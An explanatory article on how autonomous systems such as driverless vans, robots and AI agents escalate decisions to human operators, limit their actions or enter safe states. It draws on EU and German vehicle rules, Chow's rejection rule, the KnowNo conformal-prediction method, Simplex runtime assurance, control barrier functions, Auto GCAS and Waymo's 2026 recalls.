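# Calling an Operator, Limiting the Action or Entering a Safe State: How Autonomous Systems Should Handle What They Cannot Resolve Alone

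## What can an autonomous system do when it should not decide alone?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that selects and carries out actions without a person choosing each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones, insulin pumps that set their own dose, trading programs, and AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that send emails, edit files or buy things for a user. Most of what these systems do needs nobody's attention, but occasionally a situation arises that the system should not settle by itself. Designers need to plan for this beforehand, and they have three main options. The system can pass the decision to a person, change its action to stay within set limits, or move to a condition in which it can wait at low risk.

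### Actions, limits and operators

Much of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles, because regulators there have had to write it down. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis in a specific operational design domain. The operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for, such as area, weather, time of day, and types of road and traffic. A van built for dry suburban streets is outside its domain in snow, even if it is driving well. An amendment of March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, reworded some neighbouring definitions but did not change this one.

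Operating limits are bounds, fixed in advance, on what the system may do, such as a maximum speed of 30 km/h, a maximum dose or a spending cap. They differ from the operational design domain, which concerns the system's surroundings, including conditions like snow on the road. The two are often combined. For example, a manufacturer may allow a vehicle to drive in rain only below a certain speed.

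A proposed action is one that the system's planning software has selected but the system has not yet carried out. The time between selection and execution may be milliseconds for a steering command or an afternoon for an AI agent's purchase order. During that time, the action can still be checked, changed or held.

An authorised operator is a person with the formal authority, training and access to make the decision that the system passes on. All three are needed at the same time. According to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), only an authorised person who holds the driving licence for that category of vehicle may intervene remotely in France. A passer-by who drives well is therefore not an authorised operator, and a licensed supervisor whose screen has gone blank can hardly fill the role.

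### A fallen tree

Suppose a driverless delivery van with nobody on board is travelling along a two-lane suburban road after a storm. A fallen tree blocks half of its lane. There is probably room to get by, and the planning software produces a plan to steer around the branches at 30 km/h.

The van could send its camera pictures and intended path to a remote operator, ask whether to pass, and act on the reply. This is escalation, which differs from a notification because it requires a reply. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines escalation for AI agents as suspending the agent's execution until a higher authority answers. Under that definition, the answer can also come from another agent with wider permissions or from an automated workflow. In the stricter sense of the word, the decision goes to a person.

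An alarm alone gives the operator little information. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, the request describes the intended action, names the rule that stopped it, and gives the agent's reasoning about whether the rule permits it. The van would similarly send a picture, its proposed path and the reason it had not proceeded.

The operator can also have more or less control. In remote assistance, the operator gives advice and the van controls the steering and braking. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes from afar. Hans and Walter (2025) point out in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that remote driving depends far more heavily on a stable network connection. The EU regulation allows its "remote intervention operator" only to assist. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle stands still, but may not drive.

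Alternatively, the van could pass the tree without asking anyone, at walking pace and at least a metre from the nearest branch. This is action limiting, in which the system replaces the proposed action with an allowed one, usually the closest available. The van still gets past the tree, but more slowly and a little further from it than originally proposed. People are involved here too, because someone had to set these limits long before the tree fell.

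The van could also pull over short of the tree and stop. It would then be in a safe state, a condition chosen in advance in which it can remain with acceptably low risk. For road vehicles the usual term is minimal risk condition, which has several competing formal definitions, and the movement that gets the vehicle there is a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping gives more time to resolve the original question but does not answer it. The parcel is still undelivered, and the stopped van is now a second obstacle on the road.

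The same options appear beyond delivery vans. The EU regulation uses the term "control strategy" for ways of keeping a vehicle safe in difficult conditions, and its examples include a temporary cut in maximum speed, a minimal risk manoeuvre, remote intervention and collision avoidance. A sample requirement in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) obliges a robot that exceeds its safety threshold either to take protective action, such as an avoidance manoeuvre or a stop, or to ask the operator to take control. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for the AI models that direct robots, also treats constraining a task and escalating it as separate modes, alongside others such as refusing it.

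It seems better to count handing control back to a human driver as escalation than as a safe state. A handover by itself changes only who is in charge. The vehicle is still moving towards the hazard at the same speed, and it is safe only if the driver copes. Safety guidance from the University of York does count a handover as one way for a vehicle to achieve a safe state, which makes some sense when an alert driver is already at the wheel.

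### Competence and authority

A system may have to hold back for either of two quite different reasons, and the tree can supply both.

Suppose the leaves hide the far end of the trunk, and the van's sensors cannot show whether the gap is wide enough or whether a power cable lies among the branches. The van then lacks competence. Its decision may be wrong, and better sensing would solve the problem.

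Now suppose the view is perfect and the gap is ample, but the only way through crosses a solid centre line that traffic law forbids drivers to cross. Even if the van is right about every physical fact, it lacks the authority to make this choice itself.

German law deals with almost exactly this second situation. The Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021, and the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021) lists among its equipment requirements the ability to enter a minimal-risk state when the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law. The Act also requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle or enable driving manoeuvres from outside. Under the government's bill, printed as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the halted vehicle proposes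 manoeuvres for continuing the journey and supplies the data needed to judge them, and the supervisor decides whether to enable one. This procedure is the same whether or not the vehicle's software has doubts about the gap.

Rules for AI agents tend to put both reasons into one formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this one:

escalate if and only if *p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or *cost* > *B*

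Here *p* is the probability that the action will succeed, *τ* is a confidence threshold, and *B* is the amount that the agent may spend on its own. The test on *p* concerns the agent's competence, while the test on *B* concerns its authority. An agent with a £500 limit must ask before buying a £900 replacement part, even if it is almost certain that the part is the right one. Irreversibility matters to both tests, because mistakes that nobody can undo do the most harm, and an owner may also want the final say on irreversible actions however likely they are to succeed.

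The two reasons can overlap. *Think Before You Act* also prescribes escalation when an agent is uncertain whether the rules permit an action, in which case the agent lacks the competence to judge its own authority. The van would be in that position if wet leaves covered the centre line and it could not detect whether the line was solid or broken.

The distinction between lacking competence and lacking authority matters even if the van stops in front of the tree either way, partly because the remedies differ. Better sensors and more training reduce the number of cases in which a system lacks competence, but its authority changes only when somebody with the power to change the rules does so. The distinction also affects which response helps. Slowing to walking pace makes a misjudged gap much less dangerous, so limiting the action helps a van that may be wrong, but it does not make crossing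 the line lawful. Escalation can settle a question of authority at once, but it settles a question of competence only if the operator can see or understand something that the van cannot. An operator looking at the same leaves through the same cameras may be no better able to judge.

A person does not automatically have final authority over automation, although designers often assume so. Inagaki and Sheridan, who study how people control machines, argue that whether a person should have it depends on the context, because people have limited capabilities and authority is bound up with responsibility. The German bill also limits the human supervisor's authority. The supervisor may permit the vehicle to break a traffic rule, but the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor prescribes. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter the minimal-risk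 state instead.

### Responses in sequence

Designers more often use the three responses in sequence than choose just one, though a system with only a second to act may have to choose. The van might slow down when the tree comes into view, stop short of it, ask the operator, and then pass it at walking pace once the operator agrees. The German bill follows the same sequence of stopping, proposing, waiting and proceeding, and adds another stop if the secure radio link breaks.

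Hans and Walter explain why vehicles so often stop before calling an operator. Remote assistance requires a stationary vehicle, so a vehicle that relies on it must first stop through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which may itself disrupt traffic. A remote driver could take over while the vehicle is moving. Under the EU regulation, escalation to an operator can lead to a limited action. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may request that the vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

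Other schemes order the steps differently. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which approaches the problem from operations research, starts by tightening the set of allowed actions when a measurement crosses a hard threshold. If the breaches persist, the system reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, it needs human authorisation before it commits to anything. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) covers a robot that has run out of allowed actions. The robot stops, backs up to the last position from which it had an allowed action, searches again for a plan among more candidates, and only then requests a human to operate it remotely. The steps after stopping are presumably for getting the robot moving again, because the design assumes that braking is always available, so a robot that tried the steps only until one succeeded would never get past the first.

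In the German scheme, a person becomes involved right after the vehicle stops, whereas on the robot ladder this is the last step. The difference makes sense if the robot's problem is usually competence, which more planning may fix, and the German vehicle's problem is authority, which planning cannot fix. Calling people last may encourage stopping too readily, and a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use. The robot framework therefore treats the rate at which a robot reaches each rung as a measure to report alongside its collision rate.

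### What the choice depends on

Which responses suit a case, and in what order, depends on several conditions, most obviously time. A van standing in front of the tree can wait several minutes for an answer. If the tree falls 20 metres ahead of a van doing 50 km/h, the van would reach it in about 1.4 seconds, which is too soon for an operator to take part in the decision. According to *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025), a person called for help has to turn away from the previous task, take in the situation, understand the hazards and form a plan. The German bill therefore requires the vehicle to signal its need for an approval with enough time in reserve.

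It also matters whether the harm can be undone. A crushed hand is more serious than a scratched door partly because the injury may be permanent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* applies the same idea to office work by requiring approval before an agent sends emails, deletes files or makes purchases.

Limiting an autonomous system's actions depends on whether people can write the limits down. Software can specify clearance in metres and speed in kilometres per hour. It is much harder to write a rule for interpreting a resident who waves both arms from the far side of a tree, because the gesture may mean "come on, there's room" or "stop, that cable is live".

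The system must also be able to reach a safe state. On a road with a wide verge, the van can pull over almost anywhere, but if the tree has fallen just beyond a level crossing, the nearest place to stop may be on the rails. An aircraft in flight cannot pull over.

Finally, escalation works only if a capable operator answers. The operator may be busy, the connection may be down, or the picture may be too poor to judge the gap. The storm that felled this tree probably felled others, so other vans may need an operator at the same time. A system that escalates therefore needs a default on silence, a fixed rule for what it does if no reply arrives by a set deadline. For the van, the obvious default is to stay where it is, provided it stopped somewhere sensible.

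These conditions often conflict, so a designer may want to quantify them and compare the expected loss from each response. But the van must first recognize the tree as a problem. Koopman's list of challenges for robotaxis begins with detecting situations that the system has not been trained to handle. A van that mistakes the branches for a shadow will not send a request, slow down or look for a place to stop.

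## How does a system know that it has reached its limits?

Escalation, action limiting and a safe state all need a trigger, a condition that the system checks while running and that interrupts the original plan when met. Engineers can build triggers from different kinds of comparison, and each kind misses different problems.

### What can set off a response

The simplest triggers compare the surroundings with the operational design domain. If the domain ends at a city boundary, the system can check its position on a map. If the boundary is vaguer, the software needs something measurable to use in its place. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) studies an automated parcel van that was to drive only in suitable light. The van's software measures the sharpness of the camera image and treats a low value as a sign that the van has left its domain.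 Both darkness and leaves on the lens trigger this check.

A fault trigger compares a component with its specification and fires when, for example, a sensor stops sending data or a brake circuit loses pressure. Such checks catch broken parts, but a camera blocked by a leaf isn't broken, so it will pass its self-test while sending the driving software a green blur or sharp but meaningless shapes.

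The sharpness check is part of what Aniculaesei and colleagues call a dependability cage, an onboard monitor that runs alongside the driving software. The cage also compares the van's behaviour with a simple model of its motion. It uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a zone ahead that must be empty, then counts the laser scanner reflections inside that zone. If there are too many, it orders an emergency stop and alerts a remote control centre. Because the cage does not need to identify the obstacle, it could stop a van for a fallen tree that the driving software had classified as a shadow.

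The team tested the cage on a one-eighth scale model and then on a full-sized electric vehicle. It responded to obstacles and to a translucent bag placed over the lens. The evaluation was qualitative, with no rates for missed obstacles or false alarms. As the vehicle approached a static object at 5 to 20 metres per second, the cage requested the stop one metre before impact. Taken literally, that is too late, because even hard braking from 5 metres per second takes about a metre and a half. The figure may instead mean that the vehicle came to rest a metre short of the object. The team's design also lends itself to formal verification, but the proof concerns the switching between driving modes, assumes negligible delays and cannot show that the scanner will detect the obstacle.

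Other triggers concern the parts of the system that learned from data. A confidence trigger compares the system's own estimate that it is right with a threshold. A novelty trigger compares the input with the training data, for example by measuring how far a new image lies from the most similar training images. The two can give different results, because a robot may have low confidence about which of two familiar bowls its owner means and high confidence about a scene unlike any in its training data. Koopman regards overconfidence in unfamiliar scenes as the great weakness of machine learning, and gives the example of freshly poured concrete, which has caused problems for two robotaxi companies. But novelty alone doesn't prove that the system is wrong, since it may still brake correctly for a car in a colour absent from the training data.

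All these triggers concern competence. A van that has a perfect view of a wide gap but would have to cross a solid centre line to use it would set off none of them. To detect that it lacks authority, a system must explicitly check the proposed action against the rules.

### Chow's rule

A confidence trigger needs a threshold, and the escalation formula for AI agents quoted earlier leaves its value *τ* open. Chow published a way to derive it in 1970. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and handing the decision over costs *d*. Let *p* be the probability that the most likely answer is correct. The expected cost of deciding alone is then

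(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

The less likely answers can be left out, since choosing one of them would only raise the chance of an error. Deciding alone costs no more than handing over when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ 1 − *d*

If an error carries a penalty of 1 and handing over a decision carries a penalty of *d* = 0.05, the system should decide alone only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. Over 1,000 decisions with a probability of being right of *p* = 0.97, deciding alone produces about 30 errors and a total penalty of 30, compared with 50 for handing them all over. With *p* = 0.90, the penalty for errors rises to 100, so handing over is better. The penalty for handing over can also vary with the situation, since an interruption is more disruptive at a busy junction than in a car park. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this more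 general form.

*d* must also include the operator's mistakes. If a request takes up time worth 0.02 and the operator gets 3% of the answers wrong, *d* is 0.05. The more mistakes the operator makes, the higher *d* is, and the more cases the system should decide alone.

Now suppose the system is overconfident and reports 0.97 confidence in cases where it is right only 85% of the time. Because 0.97 is above the 0.95 threshold, the handover trigger never fires and the system decides alone. Over 1,000 such decisions it makes 150 errors, which together cost three times as much as handing over all 1,000 decisions.

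Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out is never the case in practice. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the system only has to know which side of the threshold it is on. If handing over has a cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But when the cost of an error is high compared with that of handing over, the threshold is close to 1, where small misjudgements matter and are hard to detect. Measuring a success rate of 95% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 test cases.

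### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a confidence threshold, rather than taking the system's confidence at face value. It bases the threshold on how low the system's confidence in a correct answer can be. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this in a method called KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

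1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each letter.
2. Before deployment, the researchers collect calibration scenarios (400 in their experiments) and label the right option in each. Every scenario gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
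3. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off, *q*. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest score, because 0.85 × 401 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. These options form its prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option from the set or halts the robot if the right option is missing.

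Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead with it.

The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 401 scores are ranked. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st old score is therefore at least 341/401, just over 85%, and whenever that happens the right option is in the set. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the target holds with 99% probability for the particular calibration set drawn. For tasks with several steps, they score each scenario by the lowest probability that the model assigned to any correct step.

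This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. An overconfident model produces high scores in calibration, which lets more options into the set, so the robot asks for help more often. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still reached its target, but the robot needed help in 86% of scenarios, up from 67%.

The guarantee also requires that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set, that the person answer correctly, that the text given to the model describe the relevant objects, and that the robot be able to carry out the step it selects. The first condition is the hardest to meet on a public road, since a calibration set without fallen trees offers no assurance about them. The success rate is also an average, so a robot that meets an 85% target could succeed at nearly every task with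 mugs and fail at half of those with bowls.

In simulated tabletop tasks with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closest to the target overall among the methods compared. On a real arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, it produced correct plans in 76% of trials, against 41% without help, but it needed help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. A simpler method, tuned to the same planning success, asked for help at 72% of steps. In a real kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot planned correctly in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a step it had chosen correctly.

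Later work has addressed both of these weaknesses. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, deal with the frequent questions by training the language model with an extra penalty, which applies when the prediction set contains both the right action and a rival. The model learns to separate the two, and the usual calibration afterwards keeps the guarantee. In a simulated grid world, their robot asked for help less often than with other training methods. They also report good results on real hardware with tasks unlike those used in training or calibration, although the guarantee doesn't strictly extend to such tasks.

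In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate a robot's requests for help on failures of the whole task, including fumbles. Their robot, R2-VLA, turns images and instructions directly into movements, so it has no list of options to count. Instead, a small additional network predicts how far the proposed movement would differ from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run complete tasks at each candidate value and count the failures. They accept a value only if a robot whose true failure rate was at the permitted limit would be unlikely to fail so few times. With 100 trial runs, ten candidate thresholds, a permitted failure rate of 10% and a 10% chance of wrongly accepting at least one candidate, a threshold passes with at most three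 failures. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

Liu and colleagues trained the extra network to predict errors in the robot's movement and, unlike a novelty trigger, to ignore how unusual the input was. They deliberately gave the robot unhelpful examples, such as demonstrations of the wrong task, but the robot has no reason to ask for help if it can still act correctly. Across four simulated benchmark suites, average task success was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than with an earlier method that cannot ask for help. Some of that gain came from the expert doing part of the work, and R2-VLA met its target in most but not all settings.

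### Missed triggers and false alarms

A more sensitive trigger misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. Because real problems are rare, the false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a van's decisions needs help, and that a monitor catches 95% of those cases but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 decisions, it catches 95 problems, misses five, and raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

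False alarms have ordinary causes. When Aniculaesei and colleagues moved their cage from the model car to the full-sized vehicle, sunlight and a larger volume of sensor data produced "ghost points" in the laser scan, which they had to filter out. An accurate reading can also stop a vehicle needlessly. If a dustbin at the edge of a narrow road lies inside the cage's safety zone, the van halts, and a remote operator has to permit a smaller safety distance before the van can pass.

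Companies notice unnecessary requests for help more readily than missed ones. Each unnecessary request takes up paid staff time and delays a trip, and many at once can overwhelm the operators. When a vehicle fails to ask for help when it should, often nothing goes wrong, and there may be no record of the failure. Koopman warns that counting requests for help works against safety if managers then press for fewer of them. The count also falls when vehicles stop asking in cases where they should.

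Giving less disruptive responses more sensitive triggers can ease the trade-off, and Chow's rule supports this. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and slowing down would remove the danger at a loss of 0.005, slowing down is worthwhile as soon as the chance of an error exceeds 0.5%. A request to an operator, with a loss of 0.05, should wait until the chance exceeds 5%. A van can then slow down for many shadows and call an operator about very few of them.

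### Closed lanes and an officer's signal

In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had trouble with situations that its vehicles did not treat as problems. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited repeated incursions into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand.

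AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filings, the cars in the first eight incidents failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The driving system could then keep driving at speed in the closed lane.

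An earlier recall for similar behaviour suggests a second cause. In May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo gave two causes, which could also have acted together. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone, or it had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that detected the cones but drove between them to avoid something else gave that information too little weight. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

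The intersection recall followed a crash on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the junction looked clear, the car drove on without a signal to proceed and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an instruction while the person who gave it was out of view. A confidence trigger would typically not fire in this situation, because the junction appeared empty.

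In a third case, on 6 November, Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a Waymo car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and gave up when officers blocked it. The hesitation may have been a sign of low confidence, or the car's normal reaction to a police cruiser swerving in front of it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused as a driver by a first encounter with such a roadblock, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway. Confusion is often enough to make a human driver cautious.

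Going by Waymo's own explanation, the vehicles almost certainly did not recognize that they needed help in the intersection crash. In the closed lanes, they mostly did not either, though some of the cars in May may have detected the construction and misjudged its importance. None of these accounts mentions a car asking remote assistance for help before it went in. In a different Waymo recall, the trigger works but the response is poor. The defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is that a car on a faster road may detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, and slow down without stopping.

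Waymo's June remedy for the construction zones included better recognition, a lower speed whenever a car detects that it may be in one, and more scope for remote assistance once a car has entered one. Slowing down at a possible construction zone is sensible, but the car must first detect signs of one, and by October cars were entering closed lanes again. Since November, Waymo has kept its fleet off freeways as an interim remedy. This narrows the operational design domain to a boundary that a car can check against a map, without having to recognize construction zones on freeways.

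## How can a system change its action so that it stays within limits?

A system can stay within limits by checking every proposed action and changing any that would take it outside them. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and the component that passes, alters or replaces the actions is a safety filter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the work is divided between a primary controller and the filter. The primary controller, which may be a neural network, an ordinary program or a human pilot, performs the task. The filter keeps the system within its limits while staying as close to the proposed action as those limits allow.

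The filter works the same way whatever produces the proposals, so engineers can verify a small filter thoroughly and then update the large driving program behind it without verifying the filter again. Some systems have almost no alternative. Civil aviation rules, for example, require the worst failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no realistic amount of test flying could show that a neural network meets that standard.

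If a limit applies to the action itself, like a maximum dose or an AI agent's spending cap, software can simply compare the proposed amount with the limit and reduce the amount if it is too high. Limits on the system's situation are harder to enforce because a moving machine cannot change its situation instantly.

### The allowable set and the safe set

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate two sets of states, a state being a description of the system at one moment, such as its position and speed. The allowable set *A* contains every state that breaks no rule now:

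*A* = { *x* : *φᵢ*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every rule *i* }

Here *x* is the state and *φᵢ*(*x*) is the margin by which it satisfies rule *i*. The car belongs to this set until the moment of impact. The safe set *S* is smaller and contains the states from which the system can keep all the rules forever, given its controller and the forces it can exert. If *x* is in *S* now, the controller keeps it there from then on. The car two feet from the wall is outside *S* because no brakes could stop it in that distance.

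The safe set includes much more than the "safe state" in which a van waits for help. A van driving along an empty road with plenty of room to stop is also in it.

For a car heading straight for a stationary obstacle, the formulas are short. Let *s* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the car's speed and *b* its hardest braking. The rule is *s* ≥ 0, and the car is in the safe set if

*s* ≥ *v*² / (2*b*)

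The right-hand side is the stopping distance, so a car that doubles its speed needs four times the distance to stop. A car with worn brakes has a smaller safe set, even on the same road and under the same rule.

Few real machines have such a simple formula. Engineers can try to compute the safe set in advance, but this becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, and the usual shortcuts give a set much smaller than the true one, so the filter intervenes unnecessarily. Engineers can instead have the software test states one at a time while the system is running. The software simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, from each state and accepts the state if the simulated machine keeps every rule. Because the simulation has to stop at some point, it must end in a condition the machine can maintain. A car can come to rest, an aircraft can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft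 can settle into an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbours. Longer simulations let the software accept states further from such a condition, but their errors also grow.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, consists of a primary controller, a backup controller and a monitored switch between them. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give the switching rule in a compact form. If *u* is the proposed action, *k* is the backup controller's action and *a* is the action that the system carries out, then

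*a* = *u*, if *u* keeps the next state in the safe set

*a* = *k*, otherwise

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 metres from a stationary obstacle. It can brake at up to 6 m/s², so its stopping distance is 20² / 12 = 33.3 metres and it has 6.7 metres to spare. The driving software has classified the obstacle as a shadow and proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next 0.5 seconds. The filter, which gets the distance from a separate laser scanner, calculates the result:

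1. The car would cover 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres, leaving 29.75 metres.
2. Its speed would rise to 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s.
3. From that speed it would need 21² / 12 = 36.75 metres to stop.

If the car accelerated for half a second, it would then be 7 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, even if it braked as hard as it could. Simplex therefore rejects the proposed acceleration and brakes at 6 m/s². Half a second later, the car is travelling at 17 m/s and needs 24.1 metres to stop, with 30.75 metres left.

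If the driving software keeps sending the same acceleration command and the filter checks every half-second, the car brakes at full force for two seconds, accelerates for half a second because there is room again, and then brakes at full force again. This repeated switching, which engineers call chatter, wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. One remedy is to latch the switch so that the backup controller stays active until a separate condition releases it, such as the end of a fixed time or a person's decision to restore normal control.

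Simplex also needs a backup controller that works. In the original design, engineers must prove this beforehand, which is difficult for systems with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the proof by checking the backup plan during operation. At each step, the backup controller produces a sequence of commands that starts with the primary controller's next command and ends, for example, with the car at rest beside the road. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the car carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the car continues with the sequence it stored at the previous step.

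Both controllers can therefore be wrong without causing a crash, as long as the checker and its model are correct and the system starts with a safe sequence stored. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s steered by imperfect neural networks. Aircraft collided when the networks controlled them directly. With the checker, 15 aircraft crossed a circle at the same time and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

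A checker that rejected every command would also prevent collisions, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second property, called transparency. If every command from the primary controller leaves some way to avoid a collision, and the backup controller and checker always find it, the checker lets all those commands through unchanged.

### The closest allowed action

Full braking is more than the car needs in the first half-second. A minimally invasive filter considers all the actions that keep the system in the safe set and takes the one nearest to the proposal:

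choose *a* to minimise (*a* − *u*)², provided that *a* keeps the system in the safe set

When an action has several parts, such as steering and braking, the filter adds up the squared differences. In the example it looks for the largest acceleration *a* after which the car could still stop. Half a second later the car would have 40 − (10 + 0.125*a*) metres left and a speed of 20 + 0.5*a*, so the condition is

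30 − 0.125*a* ≥ (20 + 0.5*a*)² / 12

The two sides are equal at *a* ≈ −1.9, so the filter brakes at about 1.9 m/s². The car slows to 19.05 m/s with 30.24 metres left, which is exactly its stopping distance. The filter changed the first action very little, but this used up the car's 6.7 metres of spare room, so the car must now brake at full force until it stops.

A control barrier function spreads the correction out. This is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, the spare room will do:

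*h* = *s* − *v*² / (2*b*)

The filter now accepts an action only if

*dh/dt* + *γh* ≥ 0

where *dh/dt* is the rate at which the action changes *h*, and *γ* is a positive number that the designer sets. (Hobbs and colleagues allow any suitable increasing function of *h* in place of *γh*.) Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The car's spare room changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), so the condition becomes

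*a* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

With *γ* = 1 per second, the limit is 6 × (6.67/20 − 1) = −4, so the car starts by braking at 4 m/s² and reaches about 5.5 m/s² two seconds later. With *γ* = 2, it starts at only 2 m/s² and has to brake more sharply afterwards. A small *γ* makes the system intervene early and smoothly, while a large one leaves the driving software's commands unchanged for longer.

The distance *s* alone would be a poor choice for *h* because its rate of change, −*v*, does not contain *a*, so the condition would not restrict the pedals. Acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. Ravaioli and colleagues handle such cases by building a chain of functions, each from the rate of change of the previous one, until the action appears in the formula. Their software calculates the derivatives automatically, which is tedious and easy to get wrong by hand.

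For many vehicles the condition is linear in the action, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve many times a second. Simplex is still easier to verify and understand because it has only a few fixed manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against using either design where a simple controller would be enough or where failure would not have serious consequences. A filter costs money, adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another target.

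### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter in everyday service that corrects a human pilot, taking over an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground. This can happen when pilots black out in tight turns, lose their sense of direction or concentrate too long on a target.

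Auto GCAS follows the Simplex design, with the pilot as the primary controller and a single manoeuvre as the backup. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery and compares it with a terrain profile from a stored elevation map. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that when the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. A single manoeuvre is easier to verify than the best escape calculated for each situation, and it matches what pilots learn in training.

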